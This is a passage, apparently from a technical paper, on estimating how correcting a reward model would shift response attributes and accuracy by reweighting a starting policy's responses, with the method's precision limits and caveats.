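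If the audit set consists of the starting policy's own responses, the impossibility result no longer applies. The developer can estimate the averages after training by weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, scaled so that the weights for each prompt add up to one. Doing this with both the original and corrected scores estimates the change in each attribute and in accuracy without any training. This method works only when training changes the policy modestly. If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to $\beta$, a thousand weighted responses give about as much precision as 370 unweighted ones. If the standard deviation is three times $\beta$, ten thousand weighted responses give only about as much precision as one unweighted response, and the developer needs responses from a policy that has been optimized.

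Even the full procedure has limits. The theory covers single replies and assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which real training may not do. The comparison uses only averages, so it would miss a correction that made half of the replies overconfident and the other half too hesitant. Preference data also can't fully establish which attributes are unwanted. A developer can claim only that no substitution appeared among the attributes on the list.
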